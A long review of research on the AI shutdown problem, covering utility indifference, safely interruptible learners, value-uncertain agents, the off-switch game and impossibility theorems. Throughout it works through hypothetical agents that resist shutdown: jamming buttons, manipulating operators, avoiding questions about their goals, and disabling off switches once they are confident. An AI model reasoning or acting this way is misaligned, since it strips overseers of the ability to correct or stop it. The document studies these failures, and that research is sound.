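*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* turns the imagined intervention into a physical one, and finds two further failures. A hidden three-sided die comes up *a* with a tiny probability, *b* with the same tiny probability, and blank the rest of the time. On *a*, a mechanism keeps the button from going down. On *b*, it pushes the button down. On a blank, the button works normally. The agent maximizes

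- *q* × U_N if the die shows *a*
- (1 − *q*) × U_S if the die shows *b*
- 0 if the die is blank

The agent has no reason to touch the button, because it only counts cases in which force on the button has no effect. Setting *q* close to 1 gives a form of utility indifference, and setting the weights to the real probabilities of no press and a press gives Olah and Taylor's rule, so any problem with this agent also applies to those two proposals.

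If *q* is one half, the agent maximizes the average of U_N and U_S until it can see whether the button has been pressed. Since it will know more by then, it tries to gather resources and puts off important decisions in the meantime.

The first problem is that the agent again takes bad bets, because it acts as if the button's state had nothing to do with what people intend. Suppose an operator is walking toward the button and is 95% likely to press it, and money is equally useful under U_N and U_S. If somebody offers the agent a bet that the button will stay up, at slightly better than even odds, the agent will accept, even though it will lose 19 times in 20.

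The second problem, which the post credits to Yudkowsky, is more dangerous. If people press the button and nothing happens, they will try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombs, in the post's example. When the die shows *a*, the button never works, so the bombs could reduce U_N.

Suppose the factory machine's output is worth 10, there is an even chance that the operators will try the button, and a bombing would reduce the output to zero. In the *a* cases, the machine's expected output is then worth 5. If it gives up 1 unit of output to talk the operators out of ever using bombs, the expected value rises to 9, so it does. The die almost never shows *a*, but the machine can't see the die, so it manipulates the operators every time. Designers could tell people never to use bombs, but the post calls this solution brittle and unrealistic. The post traces both failures to the agent's strange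 view of how the button relates to people's intentions, and leaves open whether any form of indifference can avoid this.

### What people would have chosen

Armstrong also disliked having the agent compare a successful change of goal with a failed attempt at one, since people who had just seen their controls fail would panic or try something else. In a later post, *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, he tried to make the agent indifferent to people's choice itself. The agent considers what people would have chosen if it had taken some default action, such as doing nothing. It then scores every other action by that choice:

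P(people choose *u* | default) × E[*u* in those cases; *a*] + P(people choose *v* | default) × E[*v* in those cases; *a*]

Here *u* and *v* are the two possible goals, and *a* is the action under consideration.

In the post's test case, people are equally likely to choose *u* or *v* by default, and the agent has a one-in-ten chance of winning money in a lottery. If it doesn't win, *u* will be worth 0 and *v* will be worth 0.5. If it wins, it can achieve a value of 1 for whichever goal it has. Its expected utility is therefore 0.1 with *u* and 0.55 with *v*, so by default it expects 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.325.

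The agent could force people to choose *u* if and only if the ticket wins. Under the simpler forms of indifference, this plan scores very well, because *u* is always worth 1 when people choose it. Under the new rule, it lowers the agent's score. In the 5% of cases where the ticket wins and people would have chosen *v*, the agent spends the money on *u*, but the rule still scores those cases by *v*, which stays at 0.5 instead of rising to 1. The plan is worth 0.3, so the agent leaves people's choice alone.

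Armstrong noted that this agent isn't stable under reflection, though he thought compensation could make it stable. Its utility depends on what people *would* have chosen, so it has no particular incentive to keep the mechanism they actually use to choose.

A commenter applied the rule to shutdown, and Armstrong confirmed that the commenter had understood the proposal correctly. People would rarely shut down an AI that did nothing, so by default the chance of a press is close to zero. The agent therefore gives U_S almost no weight, whatever it goes on to do. If it does something terrible and people press the button, it treats the press only as evidence about whether those people would have switched off an idle machine, and in some cases it will ignore the press. Because the rule prevents manipulation by making the button nearly irrelevant, it fails the first requirement, which even the fixed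 reward met.

### Symptoms, humility and the toy problem

The commenter on Arbital's article who complained that indifference treats symptoms suggested two more direct approaches. One is to make the agent properly uncertain about what is right and define its goal indirectly, in terms of what people would want, so that it accepts correction as information. The other is to have the agent adopt its users' own preferences about whether it should shut down or change. The commenter expected both to work if researchers could solve the rest of the control problem, and objected that those working on indifference assumed both would fail. The commenter also thought mainstream AI researchers might be more receptive to corrigibility if its advocates presented it as intellectual humility.

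The repairs above support this complaint. Most of them try to keep the agent from influencing the button by making it reason with the wrong probability of a press or ignore what a press is evidence of. A humble agent would instead treat an operator's hand moving toward the button as a reason to doubt U_N. The paperclip-and-staple example shows that the causal rule can't produce this response.

But the commenter's two approaches depend on solving the rest of the control problem, and people most need an off switch when they haven't solved it. The agent that drugged people was uncertain about what satisfied them, but it still resisted shutdown because its programmers had made a mistake.

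Arbital defends the narrow problem as a "crisp subproblem" of two larger ones. The first is how to build an AI that learns values from people, whose goal must depend on what it observes without giving it a reason to control those observations. The shutdown button is the simplest case, with one observation that has two possible values and a goal already written for each. An AI that adjusted its goal according to whether people approved of its work would face the same difficulty with a far more complicated observation, and could do better by its own standards if it manipulated those people. The second problem is how to remove harmful incentives that arise from almost any goal. The button is a simple test of whether designers can remove one, and Arbital suggests that researchers might learn from a successful method how to remove others.

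Soares and colleagues thought it quite likely that the eventual account of corrigible reasoning would look nothing like a combination of two utility functions. They expected the incentive to deceive or manipulate programmers to be hard to remove in whatever framework replaced it.

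## Interruptible learners and agents unsure of their goal, 2015 to 2018

The repairs to the shutdown formula changed how an agent scores a press of its shutdown button. Two other lines of work from the same years changed the agent rather than the formula. One tried to prevent interruptions from affecting what an agent learned, so that the agent would have no reason to avoid them. The other left the agent unsure of its goal, so that a press would give it useful information about that goal.

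### Interruptions outside the task

Reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and the robot gets nothing for going outside because an operator has to shut it down and carry it in. Outdoor work therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers care more about the boxes outside. A robot that loses reward through interruptions might also learn to disable its shutdown button.

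Orseau and Armstrong warn that throwing away the data from interrupted trips is likely to introduce a bias of its own. If the operator stopped only the trips that were going badly, for example, the robot would learn only from the good ones and overrate outdoor work.

Their own method lets the interruption take over the agent's actions. A policy is a rule that sets the probability of each action in each situation. The agent normally follows a base policy, π, which it improves as it learns. During an interruption it follows a different policy, π_INT, which might make it stop moving or step back from a cliff. The probability of an action *a* is then

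θ*I* × π_INT(*a*) + (1 − θ*I*) × π(*a*)

In the simplest case, *I* is 1 if the operator has signalled for an interruption and 0 otherwise, and θ is the probability that the signal works. Both are part of the agent and not of the environment it learns about, so the learning algorithm processes an interruption as if the agent had decided to behave differently for a while.

If the interruption signal worked every time from the start, the agent might never try its own choices in the situations where people interrupt it, and so might never find the best ones. Orseau and Armstrong therefore start with θ, the probability that the signal works, below 1 and let it rise toward 1.

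They call an agent safely interruptible if, for any signals and any interruption policy, some schedule of this kind lets its base policy approach the best behavior for a world with no further interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a follow-up on groups of learning agents, gives a simpler definition. In the long run, the policy the agent learns should have the same expected value whether or not people interrupt its training.

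### One term in the update rule

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of estimates. The entry *Q*(*s*, *a*) estimates the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, the agent moves that entry a fraction α of the way toward a target, which consists of the reward *r* it has just received plus the estimated value of the next state *s′*, multiplied by a discount γ. The algorithms differ in how they value the next state:

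- Q-learning: target = *r* + γ × the highest *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) for any action *a′*
- Sarsa: target = *r* + γ × *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) for the action *a′* that the agent actually takes next

Orseau and Armstrong's proof that interruptions can mislead an agent uses an environment with two states, which I'll call home and away. At home, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 or go away for a reward of 1. While away, it can earn 1 at each step, but an interruption there forces it to take an action that earns nothing. With γ at 0.5, earning 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and staying at home forever is worth 1.8.

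Suppose the agent has learned these values and the operator then starts interrupting it half the time when it is away. The forced action is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, because the agent earns nothing for one step and can then go back to earning 1.

When Q-learning updates its estimate for going away, the target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 with or without an interruption, because the update always uses the value of the best action available in the next state, even if the agent didn't get to take it. The agent learns that the forced action is a poor one, but it doesn't lower its estimate of the value of the state where people force it to take that action.

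Sarsa uses the action the agent actually took. Its target is 2 if nobody interrupts the agent and 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 if somebody does, so its estimate for going away drifts toward 1.75. That is less than the 1.8 from staying at home, so the agent learns to stay at home, where nobody interrupts it.

The modified algorithm, Safe-Sarsa, fixes this with a small change. Its target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one, which restores the value of 2. Armstrong and O'Rourke later described this as a corrective reward, of the same kind as the correction term in the 2015 shutdown formula. The correction is αγ times the difference in value between the agent's own next action and the forced one, or 0.5α in this example. It is always zero for Q-learning.

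Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa are safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not. The proofs require a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state. Under those conditions, Q-learning finds the right values no matter who chose the actions, so interruptions affect only how fast it learns.

The drawback is that the off switch sometimes fails. One of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules sets θ at step *t* to 1 − *c*/log *t*, where *c* is a constant no greater than 1. With *c* at 1, about one press in 14 would still do nothing after a million steps. A smaller *c* makes the switch more reliable but leaves the agent fewer chances to explore. They left open whether θ could rise faster without losing the guarantee.

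### An ideal agent that does not resist

The same paper also covers a far more powerful agent, adapted from a design by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter. The agent has a list of every deterministic environment that a computer program could generate. It acts optimally for the first one that fits everything it has observed, and occasionally explores at random. No computer could run it, but it is a useful model of an agent that can learn almost anything. Orseau and Armstrong prove that, with a suitable schedule for θ, the average gap between its policy and the best uninterrupted behavior shrinks to zero. They offer this result as a counterexample to the worry, which they trace to Omohundro and Bostrom, that a superintelligent agent might resist being shut down.

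I don't think it answers the worry in the form that matters for the shutdown problem. The ideal agent's models cover the consequences of its actions, but not the chance that something will override those actions. However much it learns, it never does the calculation that led the factory machine to jam its button. Arbital makes the related point that the agents in these proofs don't reflect on or modify themselves. The results therefore concern whether an agent learns to influence its button, not whether it would keep its shutdown code if able to rewrite it.

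The proofs also don't cover an agent that foresees an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that people switch off at 2 a.m. every night, or warn before an interruption. Designers would want it to prepare, perhaps by finishing a delicate job early. But a safely interruptible agent acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, so it has no reason to prepare. They thought this problem might need a completely different solution. They were also unsure whether policy-search methods, another family of learning algorithms, could easily be made safely interruptible.

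MIRI's 2016 announcement, *New paper safely interruptible agents*, described Orseau and Armstrong's work as a new angle of attack on corrigibility. But they assume that the reward function is correct and that interruptions are a nuisance that shouldn't distort training. In the shutdown problem, people press the button because the goal may be wrong. A safely interruptible agent with a wrong goal will learn that goal perfectly, and interruptions will never teach it that people object.

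### Cake or death

An agent that is unsure of its goal could in principle learn from such objections. "Corrigibility" (2015) had rejected plain uncertainty about the goal, using the example of an agent that drugs people to satisfy them. In the same year, Armstrong studied when such an agent would have an incentive to learn what its goal should be. In his example, based on an Eddie Izzard sketch, an agent can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It gives equal probability to two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths, and it can ask its programmers which is right.

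Armstrong first shows what happens if the agent judges its future actions by its present values, under which each cake and each death is worth 0.5:

- If it asks, it has an even chance of hearing "cake" and baking one cake, worth 0.5, or of hearing "death" and causing three deaths, worth 1.5. The average is 1.
- If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, worth 1.5.

So the agent doesn't ask. This mistake is easy to correct by having the agent judge each possible future by the values it would have there. One cake is then worth 1 if the answer is "cake", and three deaths are worth 3 if the answer is "death". Asking is worth 2 on average, so the agent asks.

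The problem returns if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it knows the programmers will say "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't, its values stay evenly split, and causing three deaths is still worth 1.5. The agent therefore avoids asking, even though it already knows the answer. If it could make three cakes or cause one death, it would instead give up some utility to get somebody to say "cake".

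To remove this incentive, Armstrong proposed a condition he called "conservation of expected ethics". For every utility function *u* and every action *a*,

E[P(*u* is correct) after *a*] = P(*u* is correct) now

The condition allows the agent to expect to learn something, but not to expect its values to move in a particular direction. It is modeled on a rule about ordinary beliefs, that someone who is certain tomorrow's evidence will convince them of a claim should already believe it. Likewise, an agent that knows it will hear "cake" must already be certain that cake is right. It then assigns no value to three deaths, so it gains nothing by staying silent.

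Even this is not quite enough. Suppose the agent doesn't yet know which of the two it can make three of and which only one, but will find out before it acts. It expects to make three of whichever is easier, which is worth 1.5. Now suppose a reliable source is about to tell it that the right value is the harder one. After hearing that, it will make only one of something, worth 1, so it would rather not listen. Yet the message favors neither cake nor death overall, and the condition holds. Armstrong therefore strengthened the condition to apply given any fact *h*:

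E[P(*u* is correct, given *h*) after *a*] = P(*u* is correct, given *h*) now

If death is the easy option, the agent must now treat cake as right whether or not it listens. But Armstrong didn't know how to build an agent that satisfied this condition, and suspected it might be too strong to be useful. He turned instead to making the agent indifferent to changes in its goal.

He compared the two approaches in a later post, *Learning values versus indifference*. The cake-or-death agent expects a utility of 2 if it will learn the right answer for certain and 1.5 if it has to guess. The difference of 0.5 gives it a reason to learn and to protect whatever it learns from. But being told "death" is worth 3 and being told "cake" only 1, so it also has a reason to influence the answer. An indifferent agent is compensated so that every answer is worth the same, which leaves it no reason to manipulate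 the programmers or to care whether they can still give it an answer.

Armstrong considered using compensation to make the two ends, 3 and 1, equal while keeping the gain from learning, but he couldn't get this to work properly. A commenter replied that the agent manipulates people only because it treats what they say as true. If it treated an answer as evidence, and knew that its own pressure could also produce that answer, it would learn nothing from forcing someone to answer "death". This seems right, but the difficulty then lies in giving the agent the right model of people, which the commenter conceded nobody knew how to write down.

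### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, treats a press as evidence in this way. A robot wants to do whatever is best for a person, but doesn't know exactly what that is. It has a plan whose value to the person is *x*, which may be negative. It can carry out the plan at once, which includes disabling its off switch, or switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets the plan go ahead or switches the robot off. Both of them get the same payoff:

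| Robot's move | Person switches it off | Person lets it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | *x* |
| Act at once | *x* | *x* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(*x*) × *x*] − max(E[*x*], 0)

Here π(*x*) is the probability that the person lets a plan of value *x* go ahead. A rational person allows every good plan and stops every bad one. Waiting then gives the robot all the good outcomes and none of the bad ones, so waiting is never worse than acting. It is strictly better if the robot thinks *x* could be either good or bad.

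Suppose the factory machine estimates an 80% chance that its plan is worth 10 to the operator and a 20% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. Waiting for a rational operator to decide is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the machine leaves its off switch alone.

If the operator makes the wrong decision a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth 8 − 10*e*, which is more than 6 only if *e* is below 0.2. The same calculation for a more confident machine gives:

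| Machine's confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait for a rational operator | Operator error rate at which it stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Any error at all |

If the stakes are equal on each side, the machine defers only while it thinks the operator is less likely than it is to be wrong.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have a more realistic model of error, in which the person makes more mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about *x* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that

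Δ = σ² × *k* − |μ| × P(correction)

where *k* is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow a plan as its value rises, and a correction is a decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if presses came at random, like lightning. The first is what it gains because they don't. The gain disappears if the robot has no uncertainty or if the person's decisions have nothing to do with the plan's value. A robot that sees the person as a random part of its environment therefore never strictly prefers to wait, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the indifference results of 2015.

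"The Off-Switch Game" argues that a robot shouldn't always defer to people. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, shouldn't offer the child an off switch, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and the child can't judge whether it is doing it. This is sensible for the car, but the paper's robot applies the same test to everyone. An AI much more capable than its operators could conclude, correctly or mistakenly, that they make more mistakes than it does, and so stop deferring to them.

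Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that gets a noisy signal of what each customer wants, and found that it was most useful when its uncertainty matched the real uncertainty in that signal. Extra doubt made it more willing to wait but less able to choose a plan worth proposing, and the loss grew with the number of plans available. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance between a robot that disregards irrational people and one too inefficient to be useful.

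The robot's incentive to defer also weakens as it learns. In the game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had other sources, it might disable its off switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes this a general objection. People might tell an AI to shut down because they know something about its proper goal that it doesn't. But the AI may do better by learning the goal from observing them and then pursuing it without them.

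In the example, operators who make mistakes 3% of the time can switch the machine off while it is 80% confident in its plan, but not once it has watched them long enough to become 99% confident. If it has learned correctly, this does little harm, because its plans are good 99% of the time. But if the designers gave it a faulty rule for learning from what it sees, it may become 99% confident in a bad plan and still resist being switched off.

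*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a robot that estimates a person's preferences with a machine learning model. If the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences, though uncertainty doesn't guarantee this. In the model, the person and the robot start from the same known probabilities, which the paper describes as unlikely in real applications.

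### A sign error in the reward

Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* tests what happens when the designers get the learning rule wrong. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game. In it, a robot works toward a goal that only a person knows. In Carey's examples, the system is given the form of the person's reward function but not the value of one parameter, θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. (This θ is unrelated to the one in Orseau and Armstrong's work.) The person knows θ and gives orders, which the system treats as evidence about it.

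A safe plan is worth 1. A risky plan is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the system believes the risky plan is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54 and so always more than 1. The faulty system is still unsure about θ and still learns from its orders, but nothing it could learn about θ would make it choose the safe plan.

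The sign error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, and the person loses 50 in each of them, or 2.5 when averaged over all cases. Even if every other case earned the maximum of 2, the overall average would be 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6, so no orders can make it positive.

Carey then adds a shutdown button partway along the risky path, with shutdown worth 0 to the person, and tries several arrangements:

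| Arrangement | What the faulty system does when told to shut down | Person's expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| The system decides whether to obey | Carries on | Negative |
| Code forces it to obey | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Forced to obey, but it can go around the button | Goes around | Negative |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down | 0 |
| As above, with indifference, and going around costs a little | Shuts down | 0.9 |
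| As above, with indifference, and going around gains a little | Goes around | Negative |

The 0.9 comes from a strategy in which the person orders the safe plan, then orders a shutdown if the system takes the risky path anyway. The sound systems obey the first order and earn 1, while the faulty ones shut down and earn 0. The large reward for shutting down fails because the sound systems also shut down to collect it, so no system does any work.

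In both tests of indifference, the reward for shutting down equals the reward the system expects once it reaches the button, so a trivial loss or gain from avoiding the button determines whether it works. Carey considered keeping the system exactly indifferent at every moment, but its choice would then often be undefined. Letting the person break the tie would make the system defer whenever its actions could affect shutdown, which defeats the purpose of letting it act on its own.

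The negative totals depend on the numbers Carey chose. If the sign error occurred in 1% of cases, it would subtract only 0.25 on average, and ordering the safe plan would leave the person with about 0.75. But however rare the fault was, a faulty system, which is the one people would need to switch off, would ignore the shutdown order if it were free to disobey.

This is consistent with the theorems about the off-switch game, which assume that the robot draws correct conclusions from what people do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had listed wrongly specified models as a subject for later work. The robot defers because it is uncertain, and its designers decide what it can be uncertain about. Like the agent that drugged people, it can correct a mistake about θ but not one in the formula that contains θ, which it treats as certain. Carey points out that to avoid such mistakes it would have to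 be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and goals is intractable. Designers would have to use approximations and get those right too.

A check on the model doesn't remove the problem. Carey considers a system that obeys every order during a trial period and then acts on its own only if it predicted the orders accurately. Suppose its model represents shutting down and carrying on as the same action. The system will predict perfectly that the person orders "the action" and pass the test. After that, it will carry on whenever the person wants it to shut down.

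Carey wanted a shutdown button that would still work after large mistakes elsewhere in the system. He proposed a small module, simple enough for people to verify, that overrides the system's actions when it detects a shutdown command. The system should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a small incentive to keep it. He thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within the framework, but he didn't construct one. A capable agent would delete a stop routine like this unless it had a reason to keep it, and the 2015 formulas had failed to provide that reason.

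## From one failed formula to general theorems, 2015 to 2026

The failures of 2010 to 2015 might mean only that the researchers had picked bad formulas. The 2015 correction term, for instance, is a fairly simple way to combine the normal utility U_N with the shutdown utility U_S. The physicist Max Tegmark asked Fallenstein whether every function *U* that makes an agent maximize U_N until the shutdown button is pressed, and U_S afterward, would have the same bad consequences.

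Fallenstein answered that the question was either trivial or underspecified, depending on what "maximize U_N until the press" means.

### What counts as maximizing U_N before the press

In the 2015 model, an agent's behavior consists of a first action and a rule that picks a second action for each thing it might observe. Fallenstein saw only one reasonable rule. If the agent observes that the button was pressed, it should take the best action by U_S, and otherwise the best action by U_N. The remaining question is how to choose the first action, which the agent takes before it knows whether anyone will press the button.

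The 2015 formula makes the agent choose its first action to maximize expected U_N *given that nobody presses the button*. If the designers adopt this as their definition of maximizing U_N before the press, it determines everything the agent does, apart from ties. Any other function that satisfies the definition leads to the same actions, including using the device that presses the button whenever the agent's lottery ticket loses.

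For example, let *U′* be 1 if the agent takes exactly the actions that the 2015 agent would take, and 0 otherwise. This function has no bonus, penalty or compensation for a button press, but its maximizer still builds the lottery device. So a cleverer formula doesn't help if it produces the same behavior.

The designers could instead define maximizing U_N differently. An agent that picks the action with the highest expected U_N, including cases where the button is pressed, also maximizes U_N in an ordinary sense, and it jams the button. Armstrong's version, which sends the signal through a random event, produces a third behavior. That agent gains nothing from the lottery device but accepts ruinous bets. People can disagree about which of these agents should be described as maximizing U_N, but Fallenstein pointed out that no theorem can settle the question.

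This answers Tegmark's question but doesn't show that the shutdown problem is unsolvable. To show anything like that, someone would have to state conditions that an acceptable agent must meet, and those conditions would have to be weak enough for most people to agree with them.

### Northland and Southland

The LessWrong user Audere tried this with two conditions in *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, published on the site on May 2, 2023. A later post, *Only a hack can solve the shutdown problem*, cites the same result as M. Snyder's entry to the AI Alignment Awards contest.

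The conditions concern a utility function *U* and some event, such as a press of the shutdown button:

- **Weak indifference.** If action A has higher expected utility than action B when the event happens, and also when it doesn't, the agent prefers A.
- **Sane pure bets.** If A and B make the event equally likely, and A has higher expected utility, the agent prefers A.

An agent that violates weak indifference will accept a worse result whether or not an event happens, in order to change the odds of that event. If the event is a button press, the agent accepts that loss to prevent or cause the press, which the second and third of the 2015 requirements forbid. The condition about bets is one reading of the fifth requirement, that the agent should otherwise maximize U_N, because it requires the agent to do well when its actions don't affect the button.

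The proof uses a story in which two countries, Northland and Southland, are at war and exactly one will win. The agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either winner. The courier charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits. He is also a pacifist who will urge the king there to surrender, so the country he visits has only a 10% chance of winning. The designers want the agent to profit from the bet but not to care who wins.

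| Action | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN: go to Northland, bet on Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| NS: go to Northland, bet on Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| SS: go to Southland, bet on Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| SN: go to Southland, bet on Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

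The conditions then force four preferences:

1. NN and NS leave Northland the same chance of winning, and NS has the higher expected utility. By sane pure bets, the agent prefers NS to NN.
2. SS pays more than NS if Northland wins (0 against −0.1) and also if Southland wins (1.0 against 0.9). By weak indifference, the agent prefers SS to NS.
3. SS and SN leave Northland the same chance, and SN has the higher expected utility. By sane pure bets, the agent prefers SN to SS.
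4. NN pays more than SN whichever country wins. By weak indifference, the agent prefers NN to SN.

The agent prefers NS to NN, SS to NS, SN to SS, and NN to SN. These preferences form a cycle, like those of Omohundro's traveler between Memphis, New York and Chicago. No utility function can represent the agent's preferences over these four actions, because it would have to give NN a higher utility than itself.

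The example doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Audere says one can construct four such actions for any utility function that scores at least two outcomes differently.

An ordinary maximizer picks NS or SN, each worth 0.8, and so violates weak indifference. It pays the courier's fee because the courier will help its bet win. For the 2015 agent, a Southland victory stands for a button press. This agent considers only the no-press column, where NN scores 1.0 and SN scores 0.9. It chooses NN, which is really worth 0.1, and so violates the condition about bets.

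Audere makes the 2015 agent's mistake more vivid with a bet inside a sealed container. U_N counts the paperclips that exist a year from now, and a researcher will open the container after 364 days, long after the button has stopped mattering. The researcher will have one paperclip made if nobody pressed the button and a million destroyed if somebody did. The agent takes the bet even if the button is almost certain to be pressed.

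### How much the proof rules out

Weak indifference might seem too technical to a designer, but replacing it with a more natural condition doesn't avoid the circular preferences. Under this condition, the agent is indifferent between two actions that are equally good when the event happens and equally good when it doesn't. Audere shows that this condition and sane pure bets together imply weak indifference. Suppose A beats B whether or not the event happens, and a third action, C, has A's results and B's odds. By sane pure bets, the agent prefers C to B. By the natural condition, it is indifferent between A and C, which differ only in the odds. It therefore prefers A to B, as weak indifference requires.

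The result therefore covers a wide range of agents, but it doesn't prove that the shutdown problem is unsolvable. Audere recommends looking for agents that break one or both conditions in clear, limited ways that don't make them unsafe. An agent that turned down some profitable bets about its own shutdown would be slightly less useful, and most designers would accept that.

Commenters doubted that designers should want either condition in full. One translated the story into shutdown terms. A Northland victory stands for no shutdown, and sending the courier to Northland stands for acting in a way that looks dangerous, so that people probably press the button. Betting on Northland stands for building factories that would be expensive to wind down, and betting on Southland stands for doing work that anyone can interrupt without loss. The fee for SN is the effort of showing people that the factories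 are safe. Weak indifference requires the agent to prefer NN, which means building the factories and looking dangerous. The condition therefore rules out this honest way of lowering the chance of a press, along with the dishonest ones.

The same commenter objected to the condition about bets using the example of an AI that uses medicine to make people more intelligent and scores earlier improvements higher. The AI could run careful studies with people's cooperation, or it could release a virus that raises intelligence and also changes people's values so that they love the AI and never want to turn it off. Suppose a press of the shutdown button is almost impossible under both plans, and equally likely under each. An agent that meets the condition has to prefer the virus because it works sooner. The condition doesn't take into account that only the virus keeps the chance of a press low by interfering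 with people.

The commenter suggested a fixed-weight version of Olah and Taylor's causal rule as an alternative, but it has the same problems with bad bets and bombs.

Another commenter thought that a corrigible agent should want to shut down if its users want it to, rather than be indifferent. Someone replied that an agent that also wanted to stay on would then have a reason to influence what its users want, either by being helpful or by letting them believe it was helpful.

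### A list of forbidden actions

If the probability of a button press doesn't distinguish honest influence from manipulation, designers could instead list the forbidden actions. *Only a hack can solve the shutdown problem* examines this approach by adding two sets of first actions to the 2015 model, those that prevent shutdown and those by which the agent directly or indirectly presses its own button. To solve the problem, an agent must avoid the actions in both sets, shut down after a press, and otherwise maximize U_N within those limits.

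Once the sets are known, the problem is easy to solve. If *a* is the permitted first action with the highest expected U_N, one solution is to give the agent a utility of 1 for taking *a* and then the right second action, and 0 for anything else. The right second action is the best by U_S after a press and the best by U_N otherwise. Assuming no ties, all solutions lead to the same behavior.

The post then proves that any correct method must use the sets. Suppose a method builds a utility function from U_N and U_S alone. When both sets are empty, the agent it produces takes some first action *b*. Now suppose that *b* prevents shutdown. A correct method must produce an agent that avoids *b*, but this method doesn't use the sets, so it produces the same agent as before, which takes *b*. The post calls a construction that depends on the sets a "hack", which is the source of its title.

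The post describes its proof as trivial, and the proof is weaker than the title suggests. It changes only what counts as prevention. If designers defined prevention as anything that lowers the probability of a button press, the agent could identify preventive actions from its own forecasts, and nobody would have to list them in advance.

But the post also gives a counterexample to that definition. An agent starts behaving dangerously, which makes its operator more likely to reach for the button, and also breaks the operator's legs. If the two effects cancel, the probability of a press stays the same. Most people would call this prevention, so a definition in terms of probability isn't enough. Someone still has to define manipulation, and the agent will look for the best action that the definition permits.

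### Thornley's three theorems

In a paper published online in *Philosophical Studies* in June 2024, Thornley asked which features of an agent lead it to interfere with its shutdown button. His theorems cover more agents than the theorems of Soares and colleagues, because an agent can satisfy the premises without being an expected utility maximizer. They also concern what the agent will do, not only what it has an incentive to do.

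The theorems concern an agent's preferences between trajectories (sequences of states and actions) and between lotteries, which assign the agent's own probabilities to trajectories.

In the setting for the First Theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Its choice changes only the probability of a press. Thornley assumes six things about the agent:

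- *Option Set Independence*: its preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available.
- *Backward Induction*: it predicts what it would do at the next step, and uses the prediction to judge its actions now.
- *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation*: it doesn't care whether it tried to influence the button, as long as everything else is the same.
- *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries*: if it is indifferent between two parts of a lottery, it doesn't mind moving probability from one to the other.
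- *Transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Better Chances*: it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one.

According to the theorem, such an agent reliably tries to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what happens without a press, and reliably tries to cause a press if it prefers what happens after one.

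Suppose the factory machine puts the chance of a press at 30% if it does nothing, 10% if it argues with the operator, and 90% if it stages a fault. If it prefers running to stopping, Better Chances implies that it also prefers a 90% chance of running to a 70% chance, so it argues with the operator. Even a very slight preference for running is enough, because manipulation in this setting uses up nothing that the agent values.

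The First Theorem doesn't apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the Second Theorem shows why a useful agent can rarely lack such a preference. The Second Theorem's premises are Option Set Independence, Transitivity and *Completeness*. Completeness means that for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. This rules out "preferential gaps", in which an agent has no preference between two options and may still have none after a small improvement to one of them.

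Under these premises, if the agent has no preference between X and Y, it prefers anything better than X to Y, and it prefers Y to anything worse than X. Completeness implies that the agent is exactly indifferent between X and Y, and transitivity then implies that X and Y compare the same way with every other option.

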